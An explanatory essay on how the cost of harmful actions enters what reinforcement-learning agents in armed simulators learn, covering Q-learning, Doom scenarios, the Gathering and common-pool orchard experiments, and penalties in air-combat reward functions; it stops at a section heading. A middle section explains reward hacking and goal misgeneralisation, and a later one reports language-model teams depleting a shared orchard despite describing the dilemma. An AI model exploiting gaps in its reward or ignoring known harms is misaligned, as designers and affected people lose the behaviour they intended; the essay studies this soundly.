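# How the cost of a harmful action enters what a simulated agent learns

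## How an agent in a simulator learns whether to use a weapon

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and changes its behaviour to increase the total over time. Much of this training takes place in simulators, where an agent can fail millions of times without harming anyone. Many simulators contain weapons. Agents tag each other with beams on a grid, shoot monsters in the 1993 video game Doom, or fly simulated aircraft armed with missiles.

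An untrained agent fires more or less at random. Whether it keeps firing depends on what a shot leads to under the simulator's rules and on the numerical feedback the agent receives. A designer who wants the agent to avoid doing harm has to give that harm some weight in training. Researchers disagree about where the weight belongs, but their five proposals all use the same basic learning process. The weight could be in the simulated world's consequences, a penalty, fines imposed by other agents, a limit separate from the reward, or a cost learned from human judgements.

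### States, actions, rewards and values

A simple example is a grid world with two agents, apples that grow back after a while, and a beam that each agent can fire. The *state* is a full description of one moment, which here means where the agents and apples are and which way each agent faces. The *actions* are what an agent can do, such as step, turn or fire. The *dynamics* are the simulator's rules, which give the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step, here 1 for an apple and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation.

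Researchers call this package a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects the future. In the version in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward depends on the state, the action and the next state. A designer can therefore assign a reward or penalty to pulling the trigger or to what the shot hits.

The agent has no access to these rules. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes a set-up in which only the environment contains the dynamics and the reward function. The agent observes the resulting state and reward, and has to learn the rest from experience. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, also treat the computation of the reward as part of the environment because the agent cannot change it at will.

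Training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the simulation from start to finish). Later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 35 steps away keeps about 70% of its weight. With γ = 0.9, it keeps about 2.5%, so the agent learns almost nothing from what happens that late. The choice of γ can therefore determine whether an agent learns to shoot.

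To choose well, the agent needs an estimate of what each action is worth. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-rated actions from then on. Q-learning, a widely used method, improves this estimate after every step. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use the standard rule:

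Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the error, which is the new estimate minus the old one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. Suppose the agent rates "fire" at 2.0, fires, receives no reward, and lands in a state whose best action it rates at 4.0. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the new estimate is 3.96, the error is 1.96, and the value of firing rises to 2.196. The value rises without any reward because firing led to a state with a higher-rated action.

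In a game that rewards only apples, a weapon gains value as each update carries value backwards along the sequence. The agent first learns that states without a rival yield many apples. The value of the shot that removes the rival rises next, because it leads to such a state, and then the value of aiming rises.

None of this happens unless the agent hits the rival at least a few times by accident. Leibo and colleagues make their agents act at random with a probability that falls from 1.0 to 0.1 during training, and otherwise take the action with the highest value. They use a neural network to estimate the values because a list of every possible state would be far too long.

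### What a simulated weapon consists of

A gun in a simulator has only the properties that somebody programmed. *ViZDoom* (Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2016) turned Doom into a research platform on which a scenario's designer draws the map, programs the mechanics, decides what ends an episode and sets the rewards. The scenarios included with the platform show how much these choices can vary for the same weapon.

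The designer first decides whether the agent can fire. The sample file in Farama's *Configuration files*, part of the platform's current documentation, lists buttons for moving left, moving right and attacking. Without the attack button, the agent could not fire. Farama's *Default scenarios/environments* describes such a scenario, Take Cover, in which monsters throw fireballs and the player can only step left or right. An agent trained there cannot shoot, so the fact that it never does is not evidence of restraint.

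*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of games for testing groups of agents, uses similar beams with quite different effects on the target. In Clean Up, where players eat apples and somebody has to keep a river clean, one hit takes a player out of the game for 50 steps. In Allelopathic Harvest, a game about planting berries, the first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. A second hit within 50 steps removes the target for 25 steps and takes 10 points from its reward. That is as much as the target gets from five of its favourite berries, and the shooter's reward does not change.

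Firing may also use up time or ammunition. In Allelopathic Harvest, the shooter has to wait 4 steps after each zap before firing again. Some Doom scenarios limit ammunition. In Defend the Center, monsters close in on a player in the middle of a round arena, and the reward is 1 for a kill and −1 for the player's death. A missed shot doesn't reduce the reward directly, but ammunition is limited, so each miss means one fewer kill later. In Predict Position, the player has a rocket launcher with a single rocket. The episode ends when the rocket hits the monster or a wall, so a player who misses gets no kill.

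The consequences for the shooter matter as much. In Deadly Corridor, the reward depends only on the player's distance from a green vest at the far end and a 100-point penalty for dying. Six monsters line the way, and Farama notes that a player who ignores them and runs for the vest will die before reaching it. Kills earn no points, but shooting raises the reward by keeping the player alive long enough to get closer to the vest.

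The last factor is the reward. The platform's Basic scenario puts one stationary monster opposite the player and gives 106 points for killing it, −5 for every shot and −1 for every tic (the game's unit of time) until the monster dies or 300 tics have passed. An agent that never fires ends with −300, while one that aims and fires promptly ends with close to 100, so this reward strongly discourages holding fire. The original paper lists 101 points for a kill and −5 for a miss, which comes to the same total because a single shot that kills earns 106 − 5 = 101. Kempka and colleagues trained agents on this task for 600,000 steps, with only screen images as input, and the agents learned to shoot competently.

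A variant called Basic Notifications has three monsters, and a message on the screen names the one to kill. The agent gets 106 points for killing that monster and loses 44 for killing either of the others. The loss is a *penalty*, a negative reward that the designer attaches to a listed event. It is the only thing in the scenario's description that makes a wrong kill worse than a miss.

Designers sometimes penalize shooting for reasons other than harm. *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a Doom agent that receives a negative reward whenever it shoots or loses ammunition. The game's score, kills minus suicides, changes too rarely for the agent to learn which actions helped, so the designers added this penalty and other rewards to speed up learning.

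Some simulators let the designer set the rewards and penalties for an agent's actions. Farama's *Battle* documents a simulated fight between two teams of 81 agents. By default, an agent loses 0.1 in reward for every attack, gains 0.2 for attacking an opponent, and gains 5 for a kill. Hitting an opponent therefore brings a net gain of 0.1 even without a kill. Raising the attack penalty to 0.3 turns that gain into a loss of 0.1, although the reward for an eventual kill may still outweigh the losses from the hits leading up to it.

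### Consequences that the agent cannot learn from

*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces any learning problem to three signals that pass between an agent and its environment: actions, states and rewards. The agent chooses the actions, so it learns about the world only through states and rewards. It can therefore learn to avoid a harm only if that harm affects the states or rewards it receives.

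An agent cannot respond to a consequence that appears in neither the dynamics nor any training signal. Suppose two copies of a shooting game have the same code, but the designer's notes describe the targets as empty machines in one and as people in the other. Agents in the two copies receive the same states and rewards for the same actions, so the same learning algorithm will produce the same policy in both, apart from chance. Longer training or a larger network would not change this, because the data contain no difference to learn.

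A harm can be part of the simulator's dynamics and still have little effect on what an agent learns. In Battle, attacks on teammates do no damage. Farama's *Combined Arms* describes a sister simulator in which agents can attack their own side but receive no reward for it. The teammate loses health, but the shooter's immediate reward is only the −0.1 penalty for any attack. The injury can still reduce the shooter's later rewards if the weakened team leaves more opponents alive to attack the shooter. If that effect is small, or comes so late that discounting nearly removes it, the harm will barely change the action values.

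The agent can learn from a loss without observing its cause, as long as the loss affects the rewards it trains on. If gunfire draws an enemy from a room the agent cannot see, the damage the enemy does still lowers the average return after firing, so the agent learns a lower value for firing.

"Any training signal" includes training an agent received before it entered the simulator. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well five large multimodal models, which companies had already trained on text and images, played a shooting game. On the cooperative level, agents earn their team extra reward by hunting chickens that attack nobody. The game's score only favors killing the chickens, so if a model spared them out of restraint, the reason would have to come from its earlier training. An agent that starts untrained and learns only inside such a game has only the game's reward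 to learn from.

### Three meanings of "learned objective"

It is tempting to say that a trained agent has "learned the objective", and the phrase can mean three things.

"Objective" may refer to the reward that the designer wrote, such as one point per apple. Strictly speaking, the agent learned a policy that scores well on this reward, not the reward itself, which is a line of code.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a designer can either write the reward function by hand or train a neural network, called a *reward model*, to predict how a person would rate a piece of behaviour. The reward model learns from human ratings, and the agent then trains on its predictions. These predictions can fail to reflect what the raters meant. Suppose people watch clips of the apple game and give low ratings to those in which one agent tags another. If the beam is visible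 in all of those clips, the network may learn to give low scores to visible beams, and a hit from behind a wall would then not receive a low score.

The phrase may also refer to the goal that the trained policy in effect pursues. After training, the reward no longer shapes the policy, which is a rule that turns observations into actions. An observer can still ask which goal would best account for the agent's behaviour. Suppose that in every training map the only thing standing among the apples was a rival. "Remove rivals in order to collect apples" and "fire at whatever stands among the apples" would then describe the same behaviour. On a new map where a harmless bystander stands among the apples, only the second goal would lead the agent to fire.

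A written reward or a reward model can fail to match what the designer cares about, and researchers call the exploitation of that gap *reward hacking*. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) repeats a formal test from 2022, under which a true reward and its stand-in are "hackable" if the stand-in ranks one policy strictly above another and the true reward ranks it strictly below. If the designer cares about both apples and injuries, a reward for apples alone is hackable if an agent that shoots can collect more apples than a peaceful one.

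An agent trained with a faultless reward can still show the other failure, *goal misgeneralisation*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces it to a substitute goal that requires much the same behaviour as the intended one during training but different behaviour afterwards. The policy then acts as if it pursued the substitute. Because researchers cannot identify that goal from the reward function, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how to predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar settings from its training history and its behaviour in familiar ones.

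### An invented example: when firing pays without a reward

The numbers below are invented. The layout is adapted from Gathering, a game in which Leibo and colleagues had two agents compete for apples, with each able to fire a beam at the other.

An agent shares a field with a rival. The agent collects 0.5 apples a step while the rival is present and 1.0 while alone. Tagging the rival takes two shots. Aiming and firing them takes 10 steps, during which the agent collects nothing. The rival never fires back, and once tagged it disappears for 25 steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and no reward or penalty for firing, hitting or tagging.

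Over 35 steps, a peaceful agent collects 35 × 0.5 = 17.5 apples. An agent that starts with an attack collects nothing for 10 steps and then 25 × 1.0 = 25 apples. The attacker gives up 5 apples in the first 10 steps but gains 12.5 over the next 25, for a net gain of 7.5. A penalty of 7.5 per tagging would cancel that gain. An agent that attacks again each time the rival returns would collect about 714 apples in 1,000 steps, compared with 500 for a peaceful agent.

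Small changes to the world or to the agent reverse the result:

| Case | Discount factor | Gain from the rival's absence | Apples given up while attacking | Net effect of firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival gone for 25 steps | none | 12.50 | 5.00 | +7.50 |
| Rival gone for 5 steps | none | 2.50 | 5.00 | −2.50 |
| Rival gone for 25 steps | 0.99 | 10.05 | 4.78 | +5.27 |
| Rival gone for 25 steps | 0.9 | 1.62 | 3.26 | −1.64 |
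| Plentiful apples, rival gone for 25 steps | none | 0.00 | 10.00 | −10.00 |

Without discounting, the attack is worthwhile whenever it removes the rival for longer than the 10 steps it takes. If a designer shortens the absence to 5 steps, the attack takes longer than the rival is gone, and the agent will learn not to use the beam even though the reward has not changed.

Discounting makes the attack less worthwhile because the loss comes first and the gain later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later apples keep most of their value and firing is still worthwhile. At 0.9, they are worth less than what the agent loses over the 10 empty steps. The gain and loss balance near 0.945. Two agents in the same field with the same reward can therefore learn opposite habits if their discount factors differ.

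None of these sums includes the rival's loss. The rival usually collects 0.5 apples a step, so it misses 12.5 apples in 25 steps of absence. This lowers the rival's return but not the shooter's, so the shooter's values would be the same if the rival lost nothing.

In the last row, apples are so plentiful that each agent collects 1.0 a step whether or not the other is there. An agent therefore gains nothing by removing its rival, and it still loses 10 steps of collecting when it attacks. Firing is never worthwhile here, however long the rival is gone and whatever the discount factor.

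## First view: the simulated world's own consequences should carry the cost

In the apple example, an agent stopped firing once its rival came back after 5 steps instead of 25, with no change to the reward. On the first view, designers can apply this generally by building a weapon's costs into the dynamics: the time a shot takes, the ammunition it uses, the rival who shoots back, and the loss of a partner's help. The agent then learns from its ordinary rewards when a shot is worthwhile.

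The main argument for this view is that no designer has to guess the right penalty. In one version of the example, a penalty of 7.5 per tagging cancelled the shooter's gain. With plentiful apples the agent needed no penalty, and with a rival gone for 50 steps the penalty would have to be 20. A fixed penalty will therefore be too high in some situations and too low in others, often within a single episode. Losses that arise from the world's dynamics vary with the situation. If the rival is far away, aiming takes longer and the agent gives up more apples. If the agent has only one round left and fires it now, it won't have it later. Q-learning carries these losses back into the value of firing without anyone having to list them.

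Another argument for this view is realism. In some laboratory experiments on shared resources, human players could pay a fee to reduce another player's score. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) replaced the fee with a beam that temporarily removes the target from the game. They argue that this is more realistic because the beam affects the game itself and not only the scores.

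### Two agents, one orchard and a beam

The best-known experiment with a weapon of this kind is Gathering, which Leibo and colleagues built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They wanted to model how conflict arises, not to restrain agents, but the design fits the first view. Two agents move around a grid and get 1 point for each apple they collect. Either can fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other agent for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit, so the only possible motive for firing at the other is competition over the apples.

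Each agent is an independent deep Q-learner with its own network. It treats the other agent as part of the environment and doesn't reason about what the other is learning. Training lasted 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

The researchers varied how long an apple takes to grow back, which determines how scarce apples are, and how long a tagged player stays out of the game. For each combination, they trained agents and measured how often the agents used the beam, counting only the time when both players were in the game.

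The agents fired their beams more often when apples grew back slowly and when tagged players were removed for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed an agent's rate of fire, the rate almost always rose.

The second result follows from who bears the cost of a hit. The victim misses apples for as long as it is removed, while the shooter has those apples to itself, so a longer removal makes the shot more valuable. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict-cost", which makes the result look odd, since one would expect agents to fight less when conflict costs more. The name makes sense for the pair of agents taken together, because either may end up as the victim, but it is misleading about the choice each agent faces. A designer who made hits more damaging to discourage them would get more shooting in this game.

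### Why retaliation did not deter

Retaliation ought to be among the strongest natural deterrents, and in Gathering both players had a beam to fire at each other. Leibo and colleagues tested how aggression affected returns by playing trained policies against each other and averaging the returns for each pairing. They took peaceful policies from the settings with abundant apples and short removals, and aggressive ones from the settings with scarce apples and long removals.

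Most of the settings where individual and joint interests clashed were prisoner's dilemmas. Two peaceful agents did better than two aggressive ones, yet an aggressive agent did better than a peaceful one against either kind of opponent. Against a peaceful opponent, an aggressive agent could remove its rival and take all the apples. Two aggressive agents typically took turns tagging each other, so each got some time alone in the orchard, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one got none.

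Being shot at thus made shooting more worthwhile. Retaliation deters an agent only if holding fire would have kept it from being shot at, so an opponent that fires whether or not it has been attacked provides no deterrent. A designer could script a rival that shoots only when shot at, but two agents that learn independently will not necessarily end up doing this, and here they mostly did not.

### The learner matters as well as the world

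Under the same dynamics, some agents learned to shoot more than others. Agents that discounted the future less fired more, as in the apple example, and Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because tagging brings a benefit only later. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even the most patient agents did not learn to attack.

By contrast, agents fired less when their replay memory, the store of recent experience from which the network learns, held a million steps rather than 100,000. More experience of the other agent makes it easier both to hit and to dodge, but according to the paper it helps dodging more.

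In *Gathering*, larger neural networks led to more shooting, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of aiming. A small network can learn to collect apples, since that hardly depends on where the rival is, but hitting a moving rival takes a more complicated policy. In *Wolfpack*, a second game in which two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one catches it, larger networks cooperated more, because coordination is the harder behaviour to learn there. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's summary of the work, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) add that the larger networks in *Gathering* tagged more at every level of scarcity.

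The explanation fits both games, although the researchers did not test aiming skill separately. If it is right, some of the peaceful agents in Gathering didn't shoot because they aimed badly, and their designer could not have distinguished this from restraint by watching them. A more capable learner in the same world would start shooting. This is a problem for the first view, because costs that seem sufficient for one network may be too low for a more capable one.

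### The "highly aggressive" AI in the press

Journalists covered the experiment in February 2017, and several read emotions into it. In *Google's AI got “highly aggressive” when competition got stressful*, Quartz asked what it means for AI to mimic human-like emotional responses. ScienceAlert wrote that the AI turned to aggressive strategies when it "feels like it's about to lose".

In the paper, "highly aggressive" describes policies that use the beam often. The agents had no signal for stress. Each agent's reward was its own apple count, so finishing ahead of or behind the other did not itself affect its training. An agent alone in the orchard with twice the apples would have had no use for the beam.

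The apples' regrowth time was fixed for each training run, and the peaceful and aggressive agents were different agents, trained with different regrowth times. ScienceAlert also described the agents as turning on each other as soon as the apples began to dwindle, which wrongly implies that the same agents became aggressive during a game. Quartz reported 40 million rounds of the game, but the paper reports 40 million steps, so Quartz overstated the number of rounds a thousandfold. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* (2017) was closer to the finding when it wrote that the rules determine whether the agents help or attack each other.

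### A weapon that agents gave up and took up again

In Gathering, each apple grows back independently of the others. Perolat and colleagues studied a harder case, a common pool that its users can destroy. An apple grows back only if other apples are nearby, so a patch that the agents have emptied stays empty until the episode ends. The chance of regrowth is 10% per step with more than four neighbouring apples and 1% with one or two. Each agent has a "time-out beam" that hits other agents and removes them from the game for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit doesn't directly change either agent's score, and the shooter loses only the time it spends chasing and aiming.

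The agents went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful, a hit brought the shooter no benefit, and the agents quickly learned not to fire. Taken alone, this phase would seem to support the first view, since the time lost by firing was enough to make agents stop.

Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the patches before the apples could grow back. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. From about episode 1,500, they started using the beam again. With few apples left, an agent that removed a neighbour could get an apple the neighbour would otherwise have taken. The agents first shot each other when apples were very scarce, then gradually began doing so when apples were more abundant.

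The group did better as a result. Because some agents were always out of the game, fewer were harvesting at any moment, and the apples lasted through the whole episode. The total harvest recovered to slightly more than its early level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents used the apples much less sustainably. A supporter of the first view can argue that a heavy penalty on tagging would have suppressed the only means these agents found of sustaining the orchard.

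The benefits were uneven, however. When only one of twelve agents could fire, it took over a territory, kept the others out and collected more than they did. Late in training, an agent did better by tagging than by not tagging, however many others tagged, so every agent had an incentive to tag. Yet the average return was highest when seven agents did not tag. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, describes the result as sustainability achieved by excluding competitors rather than by voluntary restraint.

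The agents were peaceful early on only because conditions in the orchard made shooting pointless. The rules stayed the same between episode 500 and episode 3,000, but the agents' own learning changed the state of the orchard, which changed the value of a shot. A designer who relies on consequences has to expect such shifts, and testing agents at only one point in training will not reveal them.

### When the designer takes the decision away

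An agent can learn when to hold fire only if it chooses whether to fire and tries both options often enough. In a detailed simulator, this takes a lot of computation. *BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator for air combat beyond visual range, in which F-16s fire missiles at targets up to 100 km away. Both firing and waiting have consequences in the simulation. Each aircraft has two missiles, and a missile fired from too far away is wasted. Firing early can also reveal the shooter's position, while waiting can give the enemy the first shot. The agent's available actions include setting heading, altitude and thrust, and launching missiles.

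In the dogfight experiment, though, the researchers automated the launch to limit exploration. The agent only steers, and a missile leaves the aircraft whenever the launch conditions are met. A missile flies for two to four minutes, and the reward comes only at the end of the episode: 1 for shooting down the enemy, and −1 if the agent is shot down, hits the ground or runs out of time. With one decision every 10 seconds and a limit of 16 minutes, an episode has at most 96 decisions, of which two could be launches. An agent that tried launches at random would waste most of its missiles and learn little from each.

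The trained agent came to win more fights than it lost, and it used its missiles more as training went on. Missile use rose because the agent had learned to fly into positions where the simulator fired for it, so the increase is not evidence of a growing readiness to fire. The agent never learned whether to fire once a target was in range. Even if it had been free to choose, it would have had a strong incentive to fire, since an agent that never shot anyone down would end with −1.

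The first view has a practical limit. Realistic consequences tend to be rare and late, which makes them hard to learn from. A designer with limited computing power therefore has good reason to remove the decision that the consequences were meant to shape.

### Newer test suites

Nearly a decade later, researchers have much faster tools for this kind of experiment. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine games about conflicts between individual and group interests and runs thousands of copies in parallel on a graphics processor. Guo, Shi and colleagues report a billion steps in under three hours for the simpler games, so repeating Gathering's 40 million steps across many settings would take little computing time.

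They did not repeat it. Gathering is not among the nine games, and although two versions of the common-pool orchard let agents defend a room with a beam, behaviour there is measured by the number of apples left on the map, not by how often agents fire. In the version where each room has a single entrance, agents that learned from their own apples averaged a return of 71 and left almost no apples on the map. These figures do not show the recovery that Perolat and colleagues saw, but they do not refute it either, because the learning algorithm is different and the apples grow back at most half as fast.

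Agents in the same game averaged 338 when each received the group's total reward. Sharing the reward this way makes a victim's lost apples count in the shooter's return, which the dynamics alone did not do in Gathering. But it departs from the first view because it changes the reward.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) does use Gathering again, with policies that language models write as programs. In its version, apples always take 25 steps to return and removed players always stay out for 25 steps, so it cannot show how beam use changes with either duration. The paper describes aggression as wasting time and lowering total welfare. This is true for the two players combined, but the player who fires first could still benefit.

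Language models also let researchers test whether agents act on a consequence they can understand in words. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put teams of five identical models into an orchard with hidden rules and let them keep notes over five rounds. They tried eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, and every team eventually used up the apples. Even the strongest model described the dilemma in its notes but still helped deplete the orchard. The harm here is overharvesting rather than shooting, and each model played only three configurations. Still, the agents did not hold back even though they knew of the consequence and it affected their own scores, because each bore only part of the loss.

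### What nobody built into the world

Soon after the Gathering results, the technology publisher O'Reilly published an objection by Loukides (2017), *Artificial intelligence*. Loukides argued that the agents fire because the game lets them, so we learn nothing from the experiment. In this view, machines learn only what people build in, and an agent has no reason to discover by itself that some of the patterns reaching its sensors are human beings.

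"Nothing" is too strong, because the agents fired often in some versions of Gathering and seldom in others, although the rules allowed firing in all of them. The rest of the objection is hard to dismiss. Gathering has no bystanders who could be hit, no law against tagging, and nobody who will later hold a shot against the shooter. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own model, whose agents cannot bargain, build consensus or appeal to local officials. An agent in such a world holds fire because aiming takes time it could spend collecting apples, so nothing it has learned would stop it from firing where aiming is quick.

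Designers can add what the simulated world is missing, as Wu did with blame. In a version of the common-pool orchard with a time-out beam, each agent keeps an opinion of every other agent and lowers it after seeing that agent do something antisocial. Agents within a chosen distance of one another average their opinions, so some learn of bad behaviour they did not witness. The spread of reputations made the agents more peaceful and helped them collect more apples.

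The method also requires the designer to guess how large the penalty for bad conduct should be, which the first view was supposed to avoid. The designer sets how much an agent's reputation affects its reward, and fixed rules determine which acts count against the agent.

A stricter version would keep blame out of the reward altogether. In the apple example, suppose officials remove a shooter from the field after its victim returns. The attack gained the shooter 7.5 apples without discounting, and the shooter would otherwise collect 0.5 apples a step, so a 15-step suspension would cancel the gain. The designer still chooses a number, but in steps instead of points. That number may be easier to justify than a penalty because people can measure real suspensions and repair times, though for a made-up institution it is as much of a guess as a 7.5-point penalty.

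Punishment also deters less when it is delayed. With a discount factor of 0.99, the attack is worth 5.27 apples to the agent, and a suspension of about 16 steps cancels that gain if it begins as soon as the victim returns. If the officials take another 200 steps to act, even permanent removal reduces the agent's discounted return by only about 4.7 apples. The attack is then still worthwhile, although the officials enforce the law every time and impose the harshest sentence available.

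## Second view: each harmful act should have a penalty in the reward

In Gathering, the apples that a victim missed never appeared in the shooter's return. On the second view, the designer should put such losses there directly, by subtracting a number from the agent's reward each time it does something harmful:

new reward = r − λc

Here r is the reward that the task already gives, and c is the *cost*, which measures the harm done at that step. The weight λ converts cost into points of reward. If c is 1 for every shot and 0 otherwise, the agent loses λ points of reward per shot. The learning algorithm stays the same.

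A penalty can cover harms that have no consequences for the shooter in the simulation, such as an injury to a bystander who cannot shoot back. Discounting hardly weakens it because it applies at the moment of the act, whereas a suspension that began 200 steps late did not deter the attack in the apple example. The main difficulty is choosing the penalty's weight in the reward.

### The break-even penalty

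In the apple example, an attack gained the agent 7.5 apples and took two shots. A penalty of p per shot reduces the gain to 7.5 − 2p, which is zero at the *break-even penalty* of p = 3.75. If the penalty is 3.70, an attack still gains 0.1 and a fully trained agent will attack every time, but at 3.80 an attack loses 0.1 and the agent will never attack.

The break-even penalty depends on the world. If the rival stays away for D steps, the attack gains 0.5D apples and loses 5, so the break-even penalty is (0.5D − 5)/2 for each of the two shots. Lengthening the absence from 25 to 50 steps raises the net gain from 7.5 to 20 apples and the break-even penalty from 3.75 to 10. A designer who tested a penalty of 5 per shot with the shorter absence would see no shooting, but with the longer one an agent could fire both shots and still come out 10 apples ahead.

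A penalty of 11 would stop the attacks in both worlds, but it might also stop shots that the designer wants. Suppose a single shot could drive off a pest that would otherwise eat 8 apples. With a penalty of 11 points per shot, the agent would leave the pest alone.

The break-even penalty also depends on the agent's accuracy. An agent that misses half its shots needs four on average to tag its rival. If the extra shots take no extra time, its break-even penalty is 7.5/4, or about 1.9 per shot. A penalty of 3 would therefore deter this agent but not one that never misses.

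One way to avoid guessing the size of a penalty is to set it above the largest possible gain. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) applies this to an aircraft that chases a target while keeping it in a camera's view. The reward for progress cannot exceed 1 per step. Penalties for losing sight of the target, nearing a stall or turning too hard have weights above 1, so at or near full strength they can make a step a net loss even when the aircraft is closing in.

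A penalty works well when it falls in the same step as the benefit, but the benefit of a shot can build up over hundreds of steps. In a 1,000-step episode in the orchard, an agent that spent the first 10 steps permanently removing its rival would end up 490 apples ahead. To outweigh even this gain, the penalty would have to exceed 245 per shot.

A better method is to base the penalty on the harm. The rival misses 0.5 apples for every step it is absent. If c counts those apples and λ is 1, the shooter gains 0.5D − 5 apples from an attack and is penalized 0.5D, for a net loss of 5 however long the absence lasts. The designer doesn't need to know the shooter's gain. This addresses much of the first view's objection to fixed penalties, if the simulator can measure the harm.

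The penalty does not deter shots that gain the shooter more than the victim loses. If the shooter were a faster picker and gained 0.8 apples for every 0.5 the victim missed, an attack would again increase the shooter's net reward once the victim's absence exceeded about 17 steps. To prevent that, a designer would have to raise λ, and would again have to estimate the shooter's gains.

### What real reward functions charge for

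Many published reward functions for armed agents contain penalties, but few of them measure harm to others. An early example is the Doom agent that Lample and Chaplot built in 2016 for *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent loses reward for suicides, for shooting, and for losing its own health or ammunition. It gains reward for kills and for picking up health packs, weapons and ammunition. Kills are the only effect on others that changes the reward, and they increase it.

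Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, trained an agent to fly an aircraft, pursue an opponent, lock on to it and launch its only missile. The agent gains 800 points for a hit and loses 6 for launching. At every step it also loses points for its distance from the target and for pointing away from it, which encourages pursuit, and for flying above or below a set altitude band.

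The researchers added a 6-point launch penalty to discourage unnecessary launches. By itself it discourages very few, because a hit earns 800 points and launching therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit exceeds 6/800, or 0.75%. The agent has a much stronger reason to wait because it has only one missile. If waiting would raise the chance of a hit from 50% to 90%, launching now gives up 0.4 × 800 = 320 points, more than fifty times the penalty. Most of the restraint here comes from the limited supply of missiles in the simulated world, as the first view recommends.

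In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation*, Jung, Son and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated F-16 five missiles and five countermeasures, which neutralise incoming missiles. The agent receives a penalty for each missile or countermeasure it uses, "to encourage efficiency". A penalty meant to protect people would differ between the two, since only the missile can hurt anyone.

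Some designers penalize agents for destroying friendly aircraft. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) simulated battles between teams. A kill earns 1 to 2 points, depending on the attacker's position and ammunition. An agent loses 2 points for being destroyed by an opponent, 2 for destroying a friendly aircraft, and 5 for leaving the map.

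The researchers chose these values so that being shot down or killing a teammate would outweigh a kill. The friendly-fire penalty outweighs most kills, but it only cancels a kill worth the full 2 points. An agent that destroys two opponents and one teammate still finishes with a total between 0 and 2 points. A separate commander policy decides whether each aircraft fights or escapes and which opponent it attacks, and its reward formula omits the friendly-fire penalty.

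Selmonaj and colleagues included remaining ammunition in the kill reward to encourage efficiency, which suggests a bonus for rounds left over. But the printed term, (maximum − remaining)/maximum, is 0 with a full load and 1 with an empty one, so the reward for a kill is larger when fewer rounds remain. The conference version, *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023), contains the same formula. The formula may be a misprint, but an agent trained on it as printed would have a reason to use up spare rounds before making a kill.

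*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) uses a later, three-dimensional simulator and penalizes shots directly, subtracting 0.1 per shot for several flying policies. The effect of this penalty depends on the rest of the reward. The attack policy earns 1 to 10 points for a kill, and a target inside the firing zone has an 80% chance of being destroyed in each simulation step, so 0.1 is negligible there. The engage policy earns at most 0.05 a step for a good position and nothing for a kill, so each shot cancels two steps of perfect positioning. Under this policy, the main benefit of shooting is to remove an enemy that could otherwise destroy the agent, which loses 5 points if destroyed. Neither reward includes a term for friendly fire.

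Some recent reward functions have no penalty for firing. Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, give 1,000 points for a victory and −1,000 for a defeat, before weighting. Smaller terms reward pointing at a nearby enemy and penalise being close to an incoming missile. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) uses a similar reward, with added terms for kills, losses and leaving the combat zone. Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, let the user choose whether to penalise launching a missile and launching a duplicate, and setting either penalty's weight to zero switches it off. The reward components they list do not include friendly fire or harm to bystanders.

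Most of these penalties protect the shooter's own aircraft, ammunition or position, because the designers wanted agents that win, and everyone outside the team is a target. A launch penalty therefore doesn't necessarily protect the people a missile might hit. If the simulation by Li, Zuo and colleagues included an airliner, launching at it would incur the same 6-point penalty as launching at the opponent.

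### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

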